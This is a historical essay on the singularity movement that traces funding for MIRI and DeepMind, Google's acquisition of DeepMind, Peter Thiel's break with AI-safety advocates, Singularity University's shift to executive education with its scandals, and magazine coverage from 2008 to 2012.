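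Later donors gave far more than the first ones. Holden Karnofsky, who had published a critique of the Institute in May 2012 and declined to recommend it, helped to lead Open Philanthropy when it granted MIRI, as the Institute was by then called, $500,000 in 2016 and $3.75 million in 2017. In 2021 MIRI announced its largest gift ever, about $15.6 million in cryptocurrency from an anonymous donor, and another $4.4 million from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain. ProPublica's figures show how uneven this made its income:

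| Year | Donations | Total income | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $756,002 | $914,898 | $644,669 |
| 2013 | $1,329,419 | $1,722,383 | $702,093 |
| 2017 | $5,846,451 | $5,937,897 | $2,123,167 |
| 2021 | $25,771,321 | $25,558,423 | $6,805,494 |
| 2024 | $595,907 | $1,534,913 | $6,508,701 |

MIRI's total income in 2021 was lower than its donations because it lost money on assets it sold. Two donors supplied more than three-quarters of that year's gifts, so MIRI depended on a few people at least as much as it had in 2007. But it now had reserves, which covered most of the difference between the $18.7 million it spent from 2022 to 2024 and the $3.4 million it received in donations. At the end of 2024 it still had net assets of $15.2 million.

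### How DeepMind's founders reached Thiel

In 2010 Hassabis was a 34-year-old neuroscientist who had earlier run a video-game studio. He, Legg and Mustafa Suleyman wanted to start a company to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). A prominent AI researcher told Hassabis that his idea for solving intelligence was "just nonsense", according to Blockworks, which draws on Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, *The Infinity Machine*. Most investors were unlikely to back a company with this aim and no product, but Thiel was already funding a conference on the subject.

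The fullest early account is Hodson's *DeepMind and Google*, a long article in the magazine *1843*. Hodson writes that Hassabis spent a year trying to get an invitation to the Summit, and that his lecture there was an "alibi" because he really wanted a minute with Thiel. The lecture was still a serious one. Hassabis compared copying the brain's wiring to trying to understand Microsoft Excel by watching the transistors in a computer. One method he thought worth borrowing was the way the brain replays experiences during sleep to extract lessons from them. His opening slide had a small logo with the name DeepMind, which nobody had used in public before.

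Hassabis refused to be interviewed for that article, and most of Hodson's 25 sources were anonymous, but Hassabis later told much the same story himself. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), a New York Times investigation, quotes him as saying he had prepared for the meeting for a year. They met at a cocktail party in Thiel's San Francisco house, which had a chessboard in the living room. Hassabis, who had once ranked second in the world among players under 14, knew that Thiel loved chess and had planned to use it as his "unique hook in".

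All three founders had some connection with Yudkowsky, who introduced Hassabis to Thiel. In Mallaby's version, as retold in the newsletter essay *Book Review*, Legg first brought Hassabis to the Summit and introduced him to Yudkowsky, who then introduced them both to Thiel. The accounts differ mainly in who took the initiative, which Hodson credits to Hassabis and Mallaby credits more to Legg. Both could be right, since Legg knew people around the Institute and Hassabis had a plan for winning Thiel over.

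After the party the founders pitched their company to Thiel and his venture capital firm, Founders Fund, which agreed to invest £1.4 million in return for nearly half of the company. Metz and colleagues convert this to $2.25 million, and Blockworks puts it at $2.3 million, paid in December 2010. Hodson gives £2 million as the total DeepMind raised. Thiel had doubts about the location. According to another essay on Mallaby's history, also titled *Book Review*, he compared investing in British AI to investing in Cambodia. Hassabis stayed in London anyway, partly because he expected to hire the best researchers in Europe there with little competition.

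Some accounts name Jaan Tallinn, along with Peter Thiel, as an original backer of DeepMind. Tallinn corrected this in a comment, which appears online as *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*. His fund invested only in the second and third rounds and ended up with about 1% of the company.

### The sale to Google

DeepMind also found its next famous investor, Elon Musk, through Thiel. About two years after the Summit, Hassabis met Musk at a conference that Thiel's fund had organized, and then visited Musk's rocket company, SpaceX. Over lunch, Musk said he wanted to settle Mars to escape overpopulation and other dangers on Earth. Hassabis replied that this would work as long as superintelligent machines did not follow people there. Musk had not considered that, according to Metz and colleagues, and he soon invested in DeepMind to stay close to the technology.

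By the end of 2012 both Google and Facebook wanted to buy the company. Hassabis had always told his staff that DeepMind would stay independent, and historians of the company disagree about why he gave way:

- Hodson writes that he did not need to sell. DeepMind had plenty of cash and a plan to pay for its research by designing games.
- Metz and colleagues point to the market for talent. In late 2012 Geoffrey Hinton, a Toronto professor, and two of his students auctioned themselves to the large technology companies. DeepMind soon dropped out of the bidding, and Google won at $44 million. Hassabis decided that he could not compete with such buyers.
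- Mallaby describes a growing shortage of funds. According to *Book review*, a LessWrong post on his history, Thiel refused to invest again in late 2012 because DeepMind had become too expensive and too mainstream. Hassabis disliked spending his time on fundraising.

These explanations can fit together. A company can have enough cash for the coming year and still see no way to match Google's salaries for the next ten. But if Mallaby is right about Thiel, whom Hassabis had worked so hard to reach, Thiel supported the project for only one stage. The LessWrong reviewer found it bizarre that anyone could have thought AGI too mainstream in 2012.

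Google announced the purchase in January 2014 without giving a price. Payne (2014), in *Google to buy artificial intelligence startup DeepMind*, cited a report in the technology publication Re/code that the price was $400 million. Hodson gives $600 million, and Metz and colleagues give $650 million. The two later figures rest on more reporting, and are close enough that exchange rates or the treatment of staff bonuses could explain the gap. Facebook had offered the founders more money personally, but it lost because it would not accept their two conditions: that nobody would use DeepMind's technology for military purposes, and that an independent board of technologists and ethicists would oversee any AGI.

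Thiel and the other early investors earned a 5,000% return, by Hodson's reckoning. On £1.4 million, that is a gain of £70 million, or roughly $115 million at the time. The gain was about a fifth of the sale price, so later investors must have substantially diluted Thiel's original stake of nearly half. The Institute's donors gave it about $5 million in total from 2010 to 2014, so a single introduction by Yudkowsky was worth more than twenty times as much to Thiel and the other early investors.

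### Did Google embrace the singularity?

Google hired Kurzweil, bought DeepMind and gave money to Singularity University. These moves suggested that the company had adopted the singularity as a goal, but the best evidence for this concerns one person, Larry Page, the co-founder who was then chief executive. His father had studied neural networks, the brain-inspired programs behind most of today's AI, in the 1960s. According to Hodson, Page said early in his career that he had built Google solely to found an AI company.

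Page's hopes were close to Kurzweil's. Metz and colleagues report that at Musk's birthday party in July 2015, Page predicted that people would merge with intelligent machines. Many kinds of intelligence would then compete for resources, and the best would win. Musk objected that the machines would destroy humanity. Page accused him of favouring humans over the digital life of the future, and the two men stopped speaking soon afterwards. According to Re/code's sources, Page led the DeepMind deal himself.

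Members of the Institute's circle had noticed this interest years before. When a LessWrong reader learned in 2011 that people spoke of Google's "AGI team", others replied that Page was very interested in AGI and that Google was about to host a conference on it. Moshe Looks, a researcher who had worked at Google since 2007, went to AGI conferences. But the commenters disagreed about whether the team existed. One said its members were doing "AGI-ish work" and not trying to build an AGI immediately, and another suspected that the phrase meant Google's research department.

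Peter Norvig, who directed that department, spoke at the Summit in 2007 and again in 2012. His appearances show that Google did not mind the association, but they are poor evidence of belief in the singularity. His second talk was about using large amounts of data, which was Google's ordinary business. In the 2009 edition of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the standard textbook in the field, Norvig and Stuart Russell discussed Good's and Kurzweil's ideas briefly and sceptically. They pointed out that every earlier technology had followed an S-shaped curve, in which fast growth eventually levels off. They also noted that mathematicians have proved limits on what any computer can work out, however clever it is. Kurzweil answers the first point by arguing that a new technology takes over when an old one levels off. Norvig and Russell agreed that this sometimes happens, but did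 not accept that anyone could count on it for centuries.

Kurzweil's job at Google was narrower than the headlines suggested. In 2012 he showed Page a draft of *How to Create a Mind*, his book on how the brain recognizes patterns, and asked him to invest in a company based on it. Page proposed that Kurzweil do the work at Google, which had the computers and the data. Kurzweil started in December 2012 as a director of engineering, a title many others there also held. By his account, Page gave him a one-line brief to bring natural language understanding to Google. A search engine that could interpret the meaning of a page, not just match its words, would give better answers and help Google sell more advertising.

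Kurzweil also saw the job as a step towards a computer passing the Turing test, which he had forecast for 2029. His team produced more modest results. In 2017 he and his colleague Brian Strope described their version of Smart Reply, a Gmail feature that suggests short answers to an email. By 2024 his title was "principal researcher and AI visionary", which suggests that Google had come to value him at least partly as a public figure.

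Google's purchase of DeepMind can also be read in two ways. DeepMind's founders wanted to build AGI, and Google took that aim seriously enough to agree in the contract to a board that would control the result. But Re/code's sources described the deal as largely a way to acquire talent, and it came only about a year after the auction for Hinton's group. Google soon put its new researchers to practical use. In 2016 DeepMind said its algorithms had cut the energy bill for cooling Google's data centres by 40%, though some insiders told Hodson that such claims were overblown.

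Page believed in something very like Kurzweil's singularity, and he had the power to hire people and buy companies accordingly. Google's researchers did not need to share his belief, and the company's leading textbook author plainly had doubts. Google's senior leaders took up the word itself later. In June 2026 Hassabis, by then head of Google DeepMind, told an audience at Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) that in ten years people would realize they had been "standing in the foothills of the singularity".

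### Thiel's break with the movement

The Institute got salaries, a conference and introductions from Silicon Valley, but one of those introductions worked against its purpose. Yudkowsky had warned for years that careless developers might build a dangerous AI before anyone knew how to make it safe. He then helped DeepMind, which openly aimed to build AGI, find its first large investor. DeepMind's founders saw no conflict. Suleyman told the New York Times that their goal was to reduce the downsides of the technology, not to stop it. But once Google owned DeepMind, the company's earlier investors no longer had a say in what it built. Musk, unhappy at losing his influence, helped start OpenAI as a rival in late 2015.

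By August 2024, when a LessWrong member posted the interview transcript *Thiel on AI & Racing with China*, Thiel had taken little part in the Institute's affairs for about a decade. In early 2023 he said that the Institute had once promoted a utopian, accelerating technology, with a little care, but that by 2015 the people he met again no longer seemed to be pushing AI forward. He said they had turned from transhumanists into something like Luddites, and compared them to an escapist camp at the Burning Man festival.

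Thiel's memory is partly accurate. When he first matched donations in the winter of 2005, the Institute's tax return still listed its purpose as creating a self-improving AI. But Yudkowsky had been writing about the dangers of building one badly since 2001, before Thiel gave money. The demand to stop came later. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which calls for an international agreement to halt work on superintelligence.

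That same month Thiel began four private lectures at the Commonwealth Club in San Francisco on the Antichrist, the figure who in Christian tradition deceives the world before its end. He said the Antichrist of the twenty-first century would be "a Luddite who wants to stop all science". According to Reason (2025), he named Yudkowsky, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the climate activist Greta Thunberg as the Antichrist's "legionnaires", because they argue for a world government to stop science. He expected such a ruler to gain power by talking constantly about Armageddon and promising "peace and safety", a phrase from one of Paul's letters. AFP's *Tech billionaire Thiel says Greta Thunberg servant of 'Antichrist'* (2025), based on recordings The Washington Post had reviewed, adds that he thought limits on technology could destroy the United States and lead to worldwide totalitarian rule.

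In March 2026 he repeated the lectures in Rome, near the Vatican, and by July he and Sam Wolfe had published a second essay on the subject in *First Things*, a journal read by conservative Catholics. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet at his 'Antichrist' theory*, summarizes the argument for *Fortune* as a claim that the Antichrist will be a kindly administrator who uses the risk of extinction from AI and other causes to justify sweeping powers. On this view, AI safety researchers are naive rather than wicked, and unknowingly help build the treaties and regulators such a ruler would need.

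Lichtenberg thinks Thiel is sincere, but observes that the Antichrist he describes closely resembles anyone who would regulate his investments. Palantir, the data-analysis company Thiel co-founded, benefits from weak oversight of surveillance, and he opposed regulation on political and economic grounds for decades before he gave religious ones. Self-interest is a reasonable suspicion, but it can't explain everything, since Thiel told the 2009 Summit that he feared slow progress more than hostile machines. Sixteen years later he still held that view, while the people he had once funded wanted to halt the research he was impatient to see.

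## How Singularity University moved from a NASA campus to executive courses

Singularity University also began with wealthy patrons, but unlike the Singularity Institute it had courses to sell. Its founders planned a long summer programme for gifted graduates and short courses for executives. The school built its reputation on the summer programme, whose brief was to help a billion people, while the executive courses cost several times as much per day. By early 2018 the school had become a company with shareholders and put the summer programme on hold. In 2025 some executives paid $50,000 to attend its four-day conference.

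### A school at a NASA laboratory

In 1987 Diamandis, Bob Richards and Todd Hawley founded the International Space University, an intensive summer course on everything to do with space. Diamandis was selling trips to space tourists when he read Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* in 2005. Friend (2025), in *How to Live Forever and Get Rich Doing It*, quotes him as saying he had to stop "all this linear shit in the space business" and concentrate on what was in the book. According to Popular Science's *Greetings From Future Camp*, he and Richards considered adding Kurzweil's subjects to the space course, then decided there was enough in them for a separate school. Diamandis approached Kurzweil in late 2007 and, according to Singularity University's *Who founded Singularity?*, pitched the idea over dinner.

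The founding conference took place on 20 September 2008 at NASA's Ames Research Center, about a mile from Google's headquarters. The technology blog Rough Type listed Kurzweil, Larry Page and Aubrey de Grey among the speakers. Google and Microsoft attended and gave money, according to a Guardian feature, *Singularity University* (2012). Kurzweil announced the school in February 2009 at the TED conference. In his talk, *A university for the coming singularity* (2009), he showed graphs of technology accelerating despite the recession.

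Pete Worden, the director of Ames and a retired Air Force brigadier general, hosted the founding conference. He was an unusual NASA manager who had once called the agency a "self-licking ice cream cone", and at Ames he recruited younger staff and made agreements with private companies. He was also a guest teacher at Diamandis's space school, which held its own 2009 summer session at Ames. In a 2009 post for The Huffington Post, Diamandis recalled Worden greeting Singularity University's first class with "Welcome to Starfleet", and thanked him and NASA headquarters for the school's home.

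NASA's role caused some confusion. The school's launch announcement, published by SpaceRef as *Singularity University Launches at NASA Ames Campus*, listed Worden as a founder. The Los Angeles Times' *Scientists and Google create Singularity University to solve big problems* (2009) named him, Diamandis and Kurzweil as people behind the project. NASA (2009) then clarified that Worden had hosted the conference and that he and his colleagues had advised the founders, but it did not want its staff to be considered founders. The school leased space in the research park at Ames. The address was still valuable to a school that had no accreditation and gave no degrees.

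Page spoke at the founding conference and later lectured at the school, and its website carried his endorsement: "If I was a student, this is where I'd want to be." Google became a corporate founder, a title the school gave to its larger sponsors. Autodesk, which makes design software, became one in February 2010, and Nokia became the fifth that November. A 2013 version of the Wikipedia article *Singularity University* also lists the biotechnology company Genentech and the Kauffman Foundation as founding partners or sponsors. It includes NASA too, although the clarification had come four years earlier.

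### The first summer

Diamandis hired Salim Ismail, who had run an in-house incubator for new products at Yahoo, as executive director. About 1,200 people applied for the 40 places in the first class. Gibson (2009), in *The School of Future Knocks*, reported applications from more than 60 countries, and the students who enrolled came from 13. The class included a doctoral student in computational biology at MIT, advisers to the president of Israel and the prime minister of Canada, and a former head of e-business at the consulting firm Accenture. The fee was $25,000, but about two dozen of the 40 students had scholarships.

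The school later also awarded places through national competitions. In 2016 its Dutch branch gave one to Danny Wagemans, a 21-year-old nanophysics student. He had shown how a water bottle with a microbial fuel cell and a graphene filter could turn urine into clean water and energy.

The first programme lasted nine weeks and had three parts. In the first, students had ten hours of lectures a day on what the school calls exponential technologies, fields such as artificial intelligence and nanotechnology that it says improve exponentially. Diamandis described an afternoon in which Vint Cerf, one of the designers of the internet, spoke on its origins and Ralph Merkle then covered the basics of nanotechnology. In the second part, each student followed a narrower track, such as forecasting. In the third, the students split into four teams to develop a project. There were no exams or papers, and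 students nicknamed the place "sleepless university".

The school called the project "Ten to the Ninth Power", or one billion. Each team had to propose something that could affect the lives of a billion people within ten years and could start almost at once. Teams therefore had to begin with existing technology, which ruled out most of what Kurzweil had written about.

One team, Acasa, wanted to print houses with a portable machine that would squeeze concrete from a nozzle. It would put up a one-storey house in two days, using 70% less energy than ordinary construction. The team had recruited the machine's inventor, Behrokh Khoshnevis of the University of Southern California. The machine could build walls but not yet roofs or foundations. At the final presentations, which were also a pitch to investors, Acasa asked for $10 million and 16 months to build a prototype home and get regulatory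 approval. One investor thought both figures optimistic, and another asked whether shanty towns had the water and sewers for a sudden burst of permanent housing.

Another team started Getaround, which lets people rent out their cars when they aren't using them. In a weekend, the students wrote an iPhone app that showed where cars were available and could unlock and start them. It was a modest answer to the brief to help a billion people, but one of its founders defended it by saying that transport, unlike cancer or poverty, was a problem they knew how to work on. Getaround soon raised $250,000 from early investors.

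Later classes produced more companies. A group of students started Matternet in 2011 to deliver goods by drone in developing countries with few usable roads. By 2018 the company described its business as automated delivery for hospitals. BioMine proposed to recover valuable materials from electronic waste using mining techniques. In *$32 Million in Series B Funding, with WestRiver Group and Boeing* (2018), Singularity University claimed 59 active start-ups and nonprofits. It said that they and firms such as Getaround, Matternet and Modern Meadow, which makes leather without animals, had together raised $290 million.

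The money raised and the 5,059 "impact initiatives" in that announcement are both poor measures of how many people were helped. A blogger and podcaster who writes as Socrates tried a more direct test. In *The Emperor Has No Clothes*, Socrates (2015) estimated that the school, then seven years old, should have reached 125 to 250 million people if it was keeping to its own timetable. His range fits a total that doubles every year and reaches a billion in the tenth. He could not name one of the "grand challenges" on which the school had directly made a measurable difference. The test is a little hard on young companies, but the school had set the target and deadline itself.

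### Why executive teaching took over

The school announced its executive courses at the same time as the summer programme, with a three-day version for heads of companies and a ten-day version for middle managers. Gibson reported an expected price of $15,000 per participant for the ten days. By 2018 the course was shorter but cost almost as much. Orlotti (2018), who writes about the space business, gives a price of $14,500 for a week, and the school's executive programme lasts five days.

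| Course | Price | Length | Price per participant-day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer programme, 2009 | $25,000 | 63 days | $397 |
| Summer programme at the 2009 price, after it grew to ten weeks | $25,000 | 70 days | $357 |
| Executive course, 2009 | $15,000 (expected) | 10 days | $1,500 |
| Executive course, 2018 | $14,500 | 5 days | $2,900 |

The gap was wider than the table shows, because most of the first summer's students had scholarships. If the scholarships covered the whole fee, the other 16 students paid a total of $400,000, or about $159 for each participant-day. A single ten-day course for 40 executives would have brought in $600,000.

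Admitting more students would not have solved the problem. Scientific American's *Singularity University* reported that the school hoped for 120 students the following summer, who would have brought in $3 million if all of them had paid in full. Six ten-day executive courses would fit into the same nine weeks. With 40 people in each, they would bring in $3.6 million, and the campus would house a third as many people at a time. These figures don't account for costs, and executives may have expected better rooms and food, but the extra costs could hardly have used up a difference of more than $1,100 per person per day.

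The school could also use mostly the same teachers for both groups. Hagel and Brown (2013), in *When the professor works at Google*, describe a part-time core faculty in 12 subject tracks and 160 guest lecturers a year, 40% of whom changed each year. Some tracks replaced as much as 85% of their material annually. Hagel and Brown admired this arrangement as a way to keep up with fast-moving fields, and thought it might be the future of higher education. It also suited a business that sold short courses, because the school had no tenured professors to pay between sessions and lecturers could give managers the same talks they had prepared for students.

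Large companies would pay still more for a private event. Socrates claimed that the school asked around $100,000 per event at first and between $250,000 and $500,000 by 2015. Ten students' fees for a whole summer came to $250,000. He summed up the business model as "Create scarcity to sell abundance" and complained that the school withheld hundreds of lecture videos for fear that people who could watch them would not pay to attend. He pointed out that Stanford and MIT had put many of their courses online for free. Those universities could do this because their students were paying for a degree as well as the lectures.

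The summer programme's return was so low that it needed a donor. Google gave $1.5 million a year, enough to pay the 2009 fee for 60 students.

### From nonprofit to company

Rob Nail, an associate founder of the school, became chief executive in October 2011. In the summer of 2012 the school said it planned to become a for-profit business, and late that year it bought the website Singularity Hub and the Singularity Summit. The new company incorporated in 2013 as Singularity Education Group and kept "Singularity University" as a brand name. It was a benefit corporation, whose directors must legally consider the public good as well as the shareholders' interests. The company dates the conversion to 2012, when the process began.

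As a nonprofit, the school could accept gifts but couldn't sell shares. Becoming a for-profit company let it raise money from investors. They would expect the business to grow, and the summer programme was its least profitable part.

In 2013 Diamandis, frustrated with the school he still chaired, started Abundance360, a yearly gathering for executives on much the same subjects. Singularity then bought its new competitor. Friend writes that the two were so similar that the school was "all but forced" to do so. One of Diamandis's friends told Friend that anyone captivated by Diamandis's energy would be disappointed when he turned to something new.

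In 2015 Socrates guessed that the school's owners were preparing to sell it, most likely to Google. But in 2017 Google stopped its annual grant to the school, and its representative left the advisory board. The school also cut 14 of its roughly 170 staff.

Other investors were more willing, and on 15 February 2018 the company announced that it had raised $32 million in a round led by the aircraft maker Boeing and WestRiver Group, an investment firm near Seattle. Boeing also took a seat on the board, filled by Bethany Tate Cornell, who ran Boeing's leadership training (Boeing, 2018). WestRiver's founder, Erik Anderson, replaced Diamandis as chairman, and Diamandis stayed on the board as "executive founder". The company said it would spend the money on digital courses, membership schemes, foreign chapters, media partnerships and a new venture for its start-ups. The list did not include the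 summer programme, though Nail said two days later that its redesign was going well.

The following year, the company bought Futurism, a technology news site, opened partner franchises in Brazil and Australia, and moved its headquarters from the NASA site to an office in Santa Clara. In November 2019 Anderson emailed the faculty to tell them that Nail was leaving and that the company would cut staff. Slashdot's *Silicon Valley's Singularity University Is Cutting Staff, CEO Exits*, which reproduces part of a Bloomberg report on the email, calls this part of an "extended decline". By late 2020 Steve Leonard was chief executive. The company sold Futurism in 2021 and its Pioneer learning platform in 2022. The buyer of Pioneer was Talespin, in which Anderson's WestRiver Group was also investing.

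### The 2018 investigation

On the day the company announced its $32 million, Bloomberg Businessweek published an investigation of the school headlined "Silicon Valley's Singularity University Has Some Serious Reality Problems". According to Orlotti's summary, the investigation found that the school's financial controller had put $13,500 of personal purchases on its credit cards and kept the cash from a $2,000 cheque. It also found that, outside the school, a court had convicted one of the school's founding organizers in 2012 of running a credit fraud in Alabama, and a board member had lost an insider-trading case in 2003, years before the school existed.

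The most serious allegations came from a former student and a former employee. The student said that an instructor had sexually assaulted her. The employee was suing the school's former chief strategy officer, claiming that he had discriminated against her because of her sex and a disability, paid her less than men in the same position, and retaliated when she complained. Neither the article nor the lawsuit proved these claims. Faculty members also told the magazine they were frustrated with the company's focus on profit.

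Nail replied within two days in *Rob Nail Commentary on Bloomberg Businessweek Article* (2018), saying that many of the accusations concerned the earlier nonprofit and people not involved in the current company. He said the company did not tolerate discrimination or impropriety, and that outside audits had repeatedly found its employment practices compliant. He did not discuss the assault allegation or the theft individually. His point about the nonprofit is legally fair, but the company had kept the nonprofit's name, founders and chief executive.

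About Google, he disputed the order of events more than the facts. He wrote that the school had decided to postpone and redesign the summer programme months before Google reduced its funding, and that this was why Google did so. The 14 staff had worked on the programme and no longer had anything to do. Google was still supporting another of the school's schemes for start-ups, and he understood that it would reconsider supporting the summer programme once the programme restarted. If he was right, the loss of Google's money did not drive the school towards executive teaching.

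### The Abundance 360 outbreak

By 2020 Singularity was the parent company of Abundance 360, which Diamandis still ran. In February 2021 Eileen Guo of MIT Technology Review reported that he had gone ahead with its conference during California's worst wave of COVID-19. The Open Notebook's *Storygram* (2021) reprints the full investigation, which draws on internal emails and messages.

The parent company had been careful about its own courses. In October 2020 it postponed its November executive programme because of the pandemic. On 30 November its head of content, James Del, warned Diamandis by email that an indoor gathering in Los Angeles looked like "a PR crisis waiting to happen", and suggested marketing only the digital version. He copied in Leonard, the company's chief executive, and Anderson, one of its main investors, so both were warned eight weeks before the event. From 5 December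 the state banned nearly all gatherings in the region, public and private.

The organizers cut the audience from a planned 127 to between 30 and 33 "patrons", who each paid $30,000 for a year's membership, or at least $900,000 in total. With speakers and staff, at least 84 people gathered in an office in Culver City from 24 to 26 January. Everyone took daily tests, but hardly anyone wore a mask and nobody had to isolate beforehand. Guo concluded that the gathering was illegal.

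The first positive result came two days after the meetings ended. Diamandis later put the number of cases at 24, including himself, although the groups he listed added up to 21. Guo had counted 32. When she asked him about that figure, he said it was "probably low" if it included family members. Nobody from his organization reported the outbreak to the county, although state law required it, and the conference's executive director told staff to stop contacting attendees and suppliers.

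Diamandis gave his side in a blog post and an interview. He described the event as a studio broadcast with a small live audience that had insisted on coming, but he had not applied for a film permit. He said illness among his staff might explain why they had not reported the cases. He would not say whether he had known about the ban. In the blog post, as reported by the Daily Journal, he wrote "I was wrong" and accepted that negative tests had given him a false sense of security. He told Guo, "Listen, I screwed up here."

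Her second article, in March, covered the aftermath. Attendees were invited to a webinar where a San Francisco anaesthetist recommended treatments that included inhaling amniotic fluid and colloidal silver, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Attendees of COVID-19 superspreader conference in California offered fake infection treatments afterward*. The US Food and Drug Administration classed seven of the recommended treatments as fraudulent for COVID-19. Attendees also received order forms. The seller was a company that Diamandis had co-founded and helped to direct, according to The Open Notebook. The Daily Beast's *Biotech Executive Apologizes for Superspreader Conference by Promoting His Unapproved Products* criticized him for promoting the company at an event meant to give infected people health information.

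### What the company sells now

Aaron Vaccaro has been the company's president since 2023. It has fewer than 250 employees and sells executive education, consulting and a business incubator. Its main course is still the five-day executive programme. Local partners hold conferences under the Singularity name, including one in Madrid in November 2024 and others in South Africa, Brazil and India. About 120 students of technology and management attended the Indian event in 2025, an audience more like the school's original one than most of its activities attract.

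Abundance360 is still the expensive part of the business. In March 2025 several hundred executives paid up to $50,000 each to meet for four days at a resort in Rancho Palos Verdes, California. The top price works out to $12,500 a day, over 30 times what a student without a scholarship paid per day in 2009. When Friend described the school in 2025, he called it "a kind of weeklong executive M.B.A. in impending technologies" and did not mention the summer programme.

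### How much of the teaching was about the singularity

Socrates opened his 2015 critique by charging that the school "is not about the singularity and is not even a university". He was right that it is not a university, and Ismail, its first executive director, used to say much the same in his talks. Socrates objected more to the school not being about the singularity, since Kurzweil was the chancellor, students got a free copy of his book, and the founders had put the word in the name. He asked which organization should be about the singularity if this one was not. Nail phoned him a day and a half after the piece was published and said that some of his points were good and some bad, but did not say which.

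According to Hagel and Brown, Singularity University chose its subjects for their likely effect on the economy and society in the next five to ten years. In 2013, that meant looking ahead to 2023 at the latest, which was before 2029, Kurzweil's date for human-level AI, and more than twenty years before 2045, his date for the singularity. A manager could use such a course to plan for warehouse robots, but Good's self-improving machines and Vinge's limit on human foresight were outside its scope. The Singularity Institute's central concern, how to make self-improving machines safe, had no obvious place in it either.

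The technology analyst Peter Glaskowsky predicted in 2009 that the curriculum would be "a painful muddle of science and science fiction". He was partly right. In the first summer a hedge-fund manager, Melanie Swan, told her class that a full simulation of a human brain should be possible by 2018, and that people might be able to back up their minds even sooner. But Ismail had read none of Kurzweil's books when Diamandis hired him, and he promised Gibson "the science, not the science fiction". Popular Science concluded that Kurzweil's name served mainly to attract attention and good teachers.

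Richards said the founders knew the "pros and cons of branding with Singularity" in advance and worried about becoming known as the "Church of Ray". The name brought them publicity and open-minded applicants, but they had to keep explaining that the school was not a cult.

Kurzweil could reasonably have rejected the charge, because his sense of the word rests on exponential progress, which the school taught constantly. His curve appeared in every team's final presentation in 2009. He told Popular Science that his book wasn't only about 2045 and that people needed to understand how quickly things were already changing. Yonatan Adiri, the adviser to Israel's president, took this lesson from the summer. He expected each graduate to have a "Singularity moment" within three to five years, meaning a chance to affect a large number of people. Almost all his classmates told the magazine that the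 programme had exceeded their expectations, but they said so before any of their projects had succeeded or failed, so their answers are better evidence that they enjoyed the course than that it worked.

Socrates was therefore right about two of the three senses of the word and too harsh on Kurzweil's. The school taught the trend that Kurzweil thought would lead to the singularity and mostly left out the event itself. That made commercial sense, because companies will pay to learn what may happen to their business in the next few years, but few will pay to learn about 2045. Abundance360 did include more speculative ideas. In 2025 its speakers discussed brain-computer implants, a billion two-legged robots by 2040, and giving people genes from tardigrades, microscopic animals that are extremely hard to kill, so that people could withstand radiation in space.

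## How magazines and documentaries presented the singularity, 2008 to 2012

The seven Singularity Summits drew fewer than 7,000 people in total, and Singularity University's summer classes had 40 to 80 students. Most people who heard of the singularity in these years probably read about it in a magazine or saw a film about it. Journalists and film-makers had to interest people who had never thought about AI, and most told much the same story, in which the inventor Ray Kurzweil had worked out from his graphs that by 2045 people would merge with machines and might never have to die.

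Kurzweil's version of the singularity made a good story, with one hero, a date and a promise that concerned every reader personally. In the magazine-style profile *When Humans & Machines Merge*, David Kushner quotes him as saying that people will one day find it remarkable that nobody could back up a brain in 2010. The Singularity Institute's main worry, that people might be unable to control a machine smarter than themselves, was harder to fit into this story and got a few sentences in some of the longest articles of the period.

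### IEEE Spectrum's special report, 2008

IEEE Spectrum, the magazine of a large professional engineering association, devoted its June 2008 issue to the singularity, partly to correct other magazines. The editor Glenn Zorpette complained in his introduction, *Waiting for the Rapture*, of "respectful and essentially credulous articles" in the science press. He thought editors who would be ashamed to print a story about UFOs would print one about mind uploading because its promoters had impressive careers, though usually not in neuroscience or biology.

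Zorpette mostly looked for contributors who had not publicly taken a side. The science writer John Horgan and the neuroscientists Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi wrote about consciousness, Rodney Brooks about machine intelligence, and Robin Hanson about the strange economy that new technology might produce. Richard Jones, a nanotechnology researcher, and Bill Arnold, who worked on semiconductors, explained where they found visions of the singularity short-sighted. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2008), in *Singular Simplicity*, wrote that the idea is so bold that it pushes disbelief aside. The summary above his article calls the story "sweeping, dramatic, simple--and wrong". Vernor Vinge, whose 1993 essay had started the modern movement, wrote the last piece.

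Zorpette's own case against Kurzweil was uneven. He asked why a mere journalist should question the claim that some people now alive will live indefinitely, and answered "Because we all know it's wrong", which is not an argument. He did better when he pointed out that the predicted breakthroughs always fell just early enough to save the people predicting them. That is a good reason to check the dates, though it doesn't prove them wrong. He also reported that Horgan, Koch, Tononi and the journalist Sally Adee all agreed that scientists knew almost nothing about how a brain produces consciousness.

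He was much less sceptical about machine minds than his tone suggests. He called the brain "a very powerful and very odd computer" and thought that engineers would eventually re-create all its functions, including consciousness. Koch, Tononi and Brooks were also confident of this, but they doubted that anyone would upload a mind soon enough to save people alive in 2008. Several experts in the issue expected conscious machines but not immortality by 2045.

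Zorpette also complained that the debate had "too much fixation on death avoidance". But his introduction opens with the human wish to escape death and closes with a joke about meeting his uploaded self in a virtual paradise. Despite his scepticism, he left readers about as uninformed about the danger from AI as the credulous people he criticized did. He gave it one sentence, which credited science-fiction writers with scenarios in which machines prey on people, and he named nobody from the Singularity Institute among his contributors.

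Some people also missed the scepticism. *The singularity*, a post on the Kottke blog, praised the issue as "devoted only to Kurzweil's idea" and described that idea as a cascade of changes set off by the first computer with greater-than-human intelligence. This is closer to I. J. Good's intelligence explosion than to Kurzweil's steady curve. Kurzweil was so closely identified with the word "singularity" that he got credit for other people's versions of the idea.

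### The New York Times at Singularity University, 2010

On Sunday 13 June 2010, the New York Times ran "Merely Human? That's So Yesterday" across two full pages of its business section. The feature was mainly about Singularity University, and it gave course prices and quoted several of the speakers. Peter Diamandis told his students that he aimed to live for 700 years, and when they chuckled, he assured them he was serious. Reason's *The Singularity Goes Mainstream* described the feature as fairly respectful.

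The other speakers Reason quotes talked about biology, and nothing they described depends on a machine smarter than a person. Jason Bobe of the Personal Genome Project pointed to forecasts that a million people would have their genomes decoded by 2014, and said the decoding machines would sit in the kitchen next to the toaster. Andrew Hessel, who had managed research at the biotechnology company Amgen, expected children to build bacteria as a school project within ten years. He also imagined hybrid pets, and plants that grow into the shape of tables and chairs.

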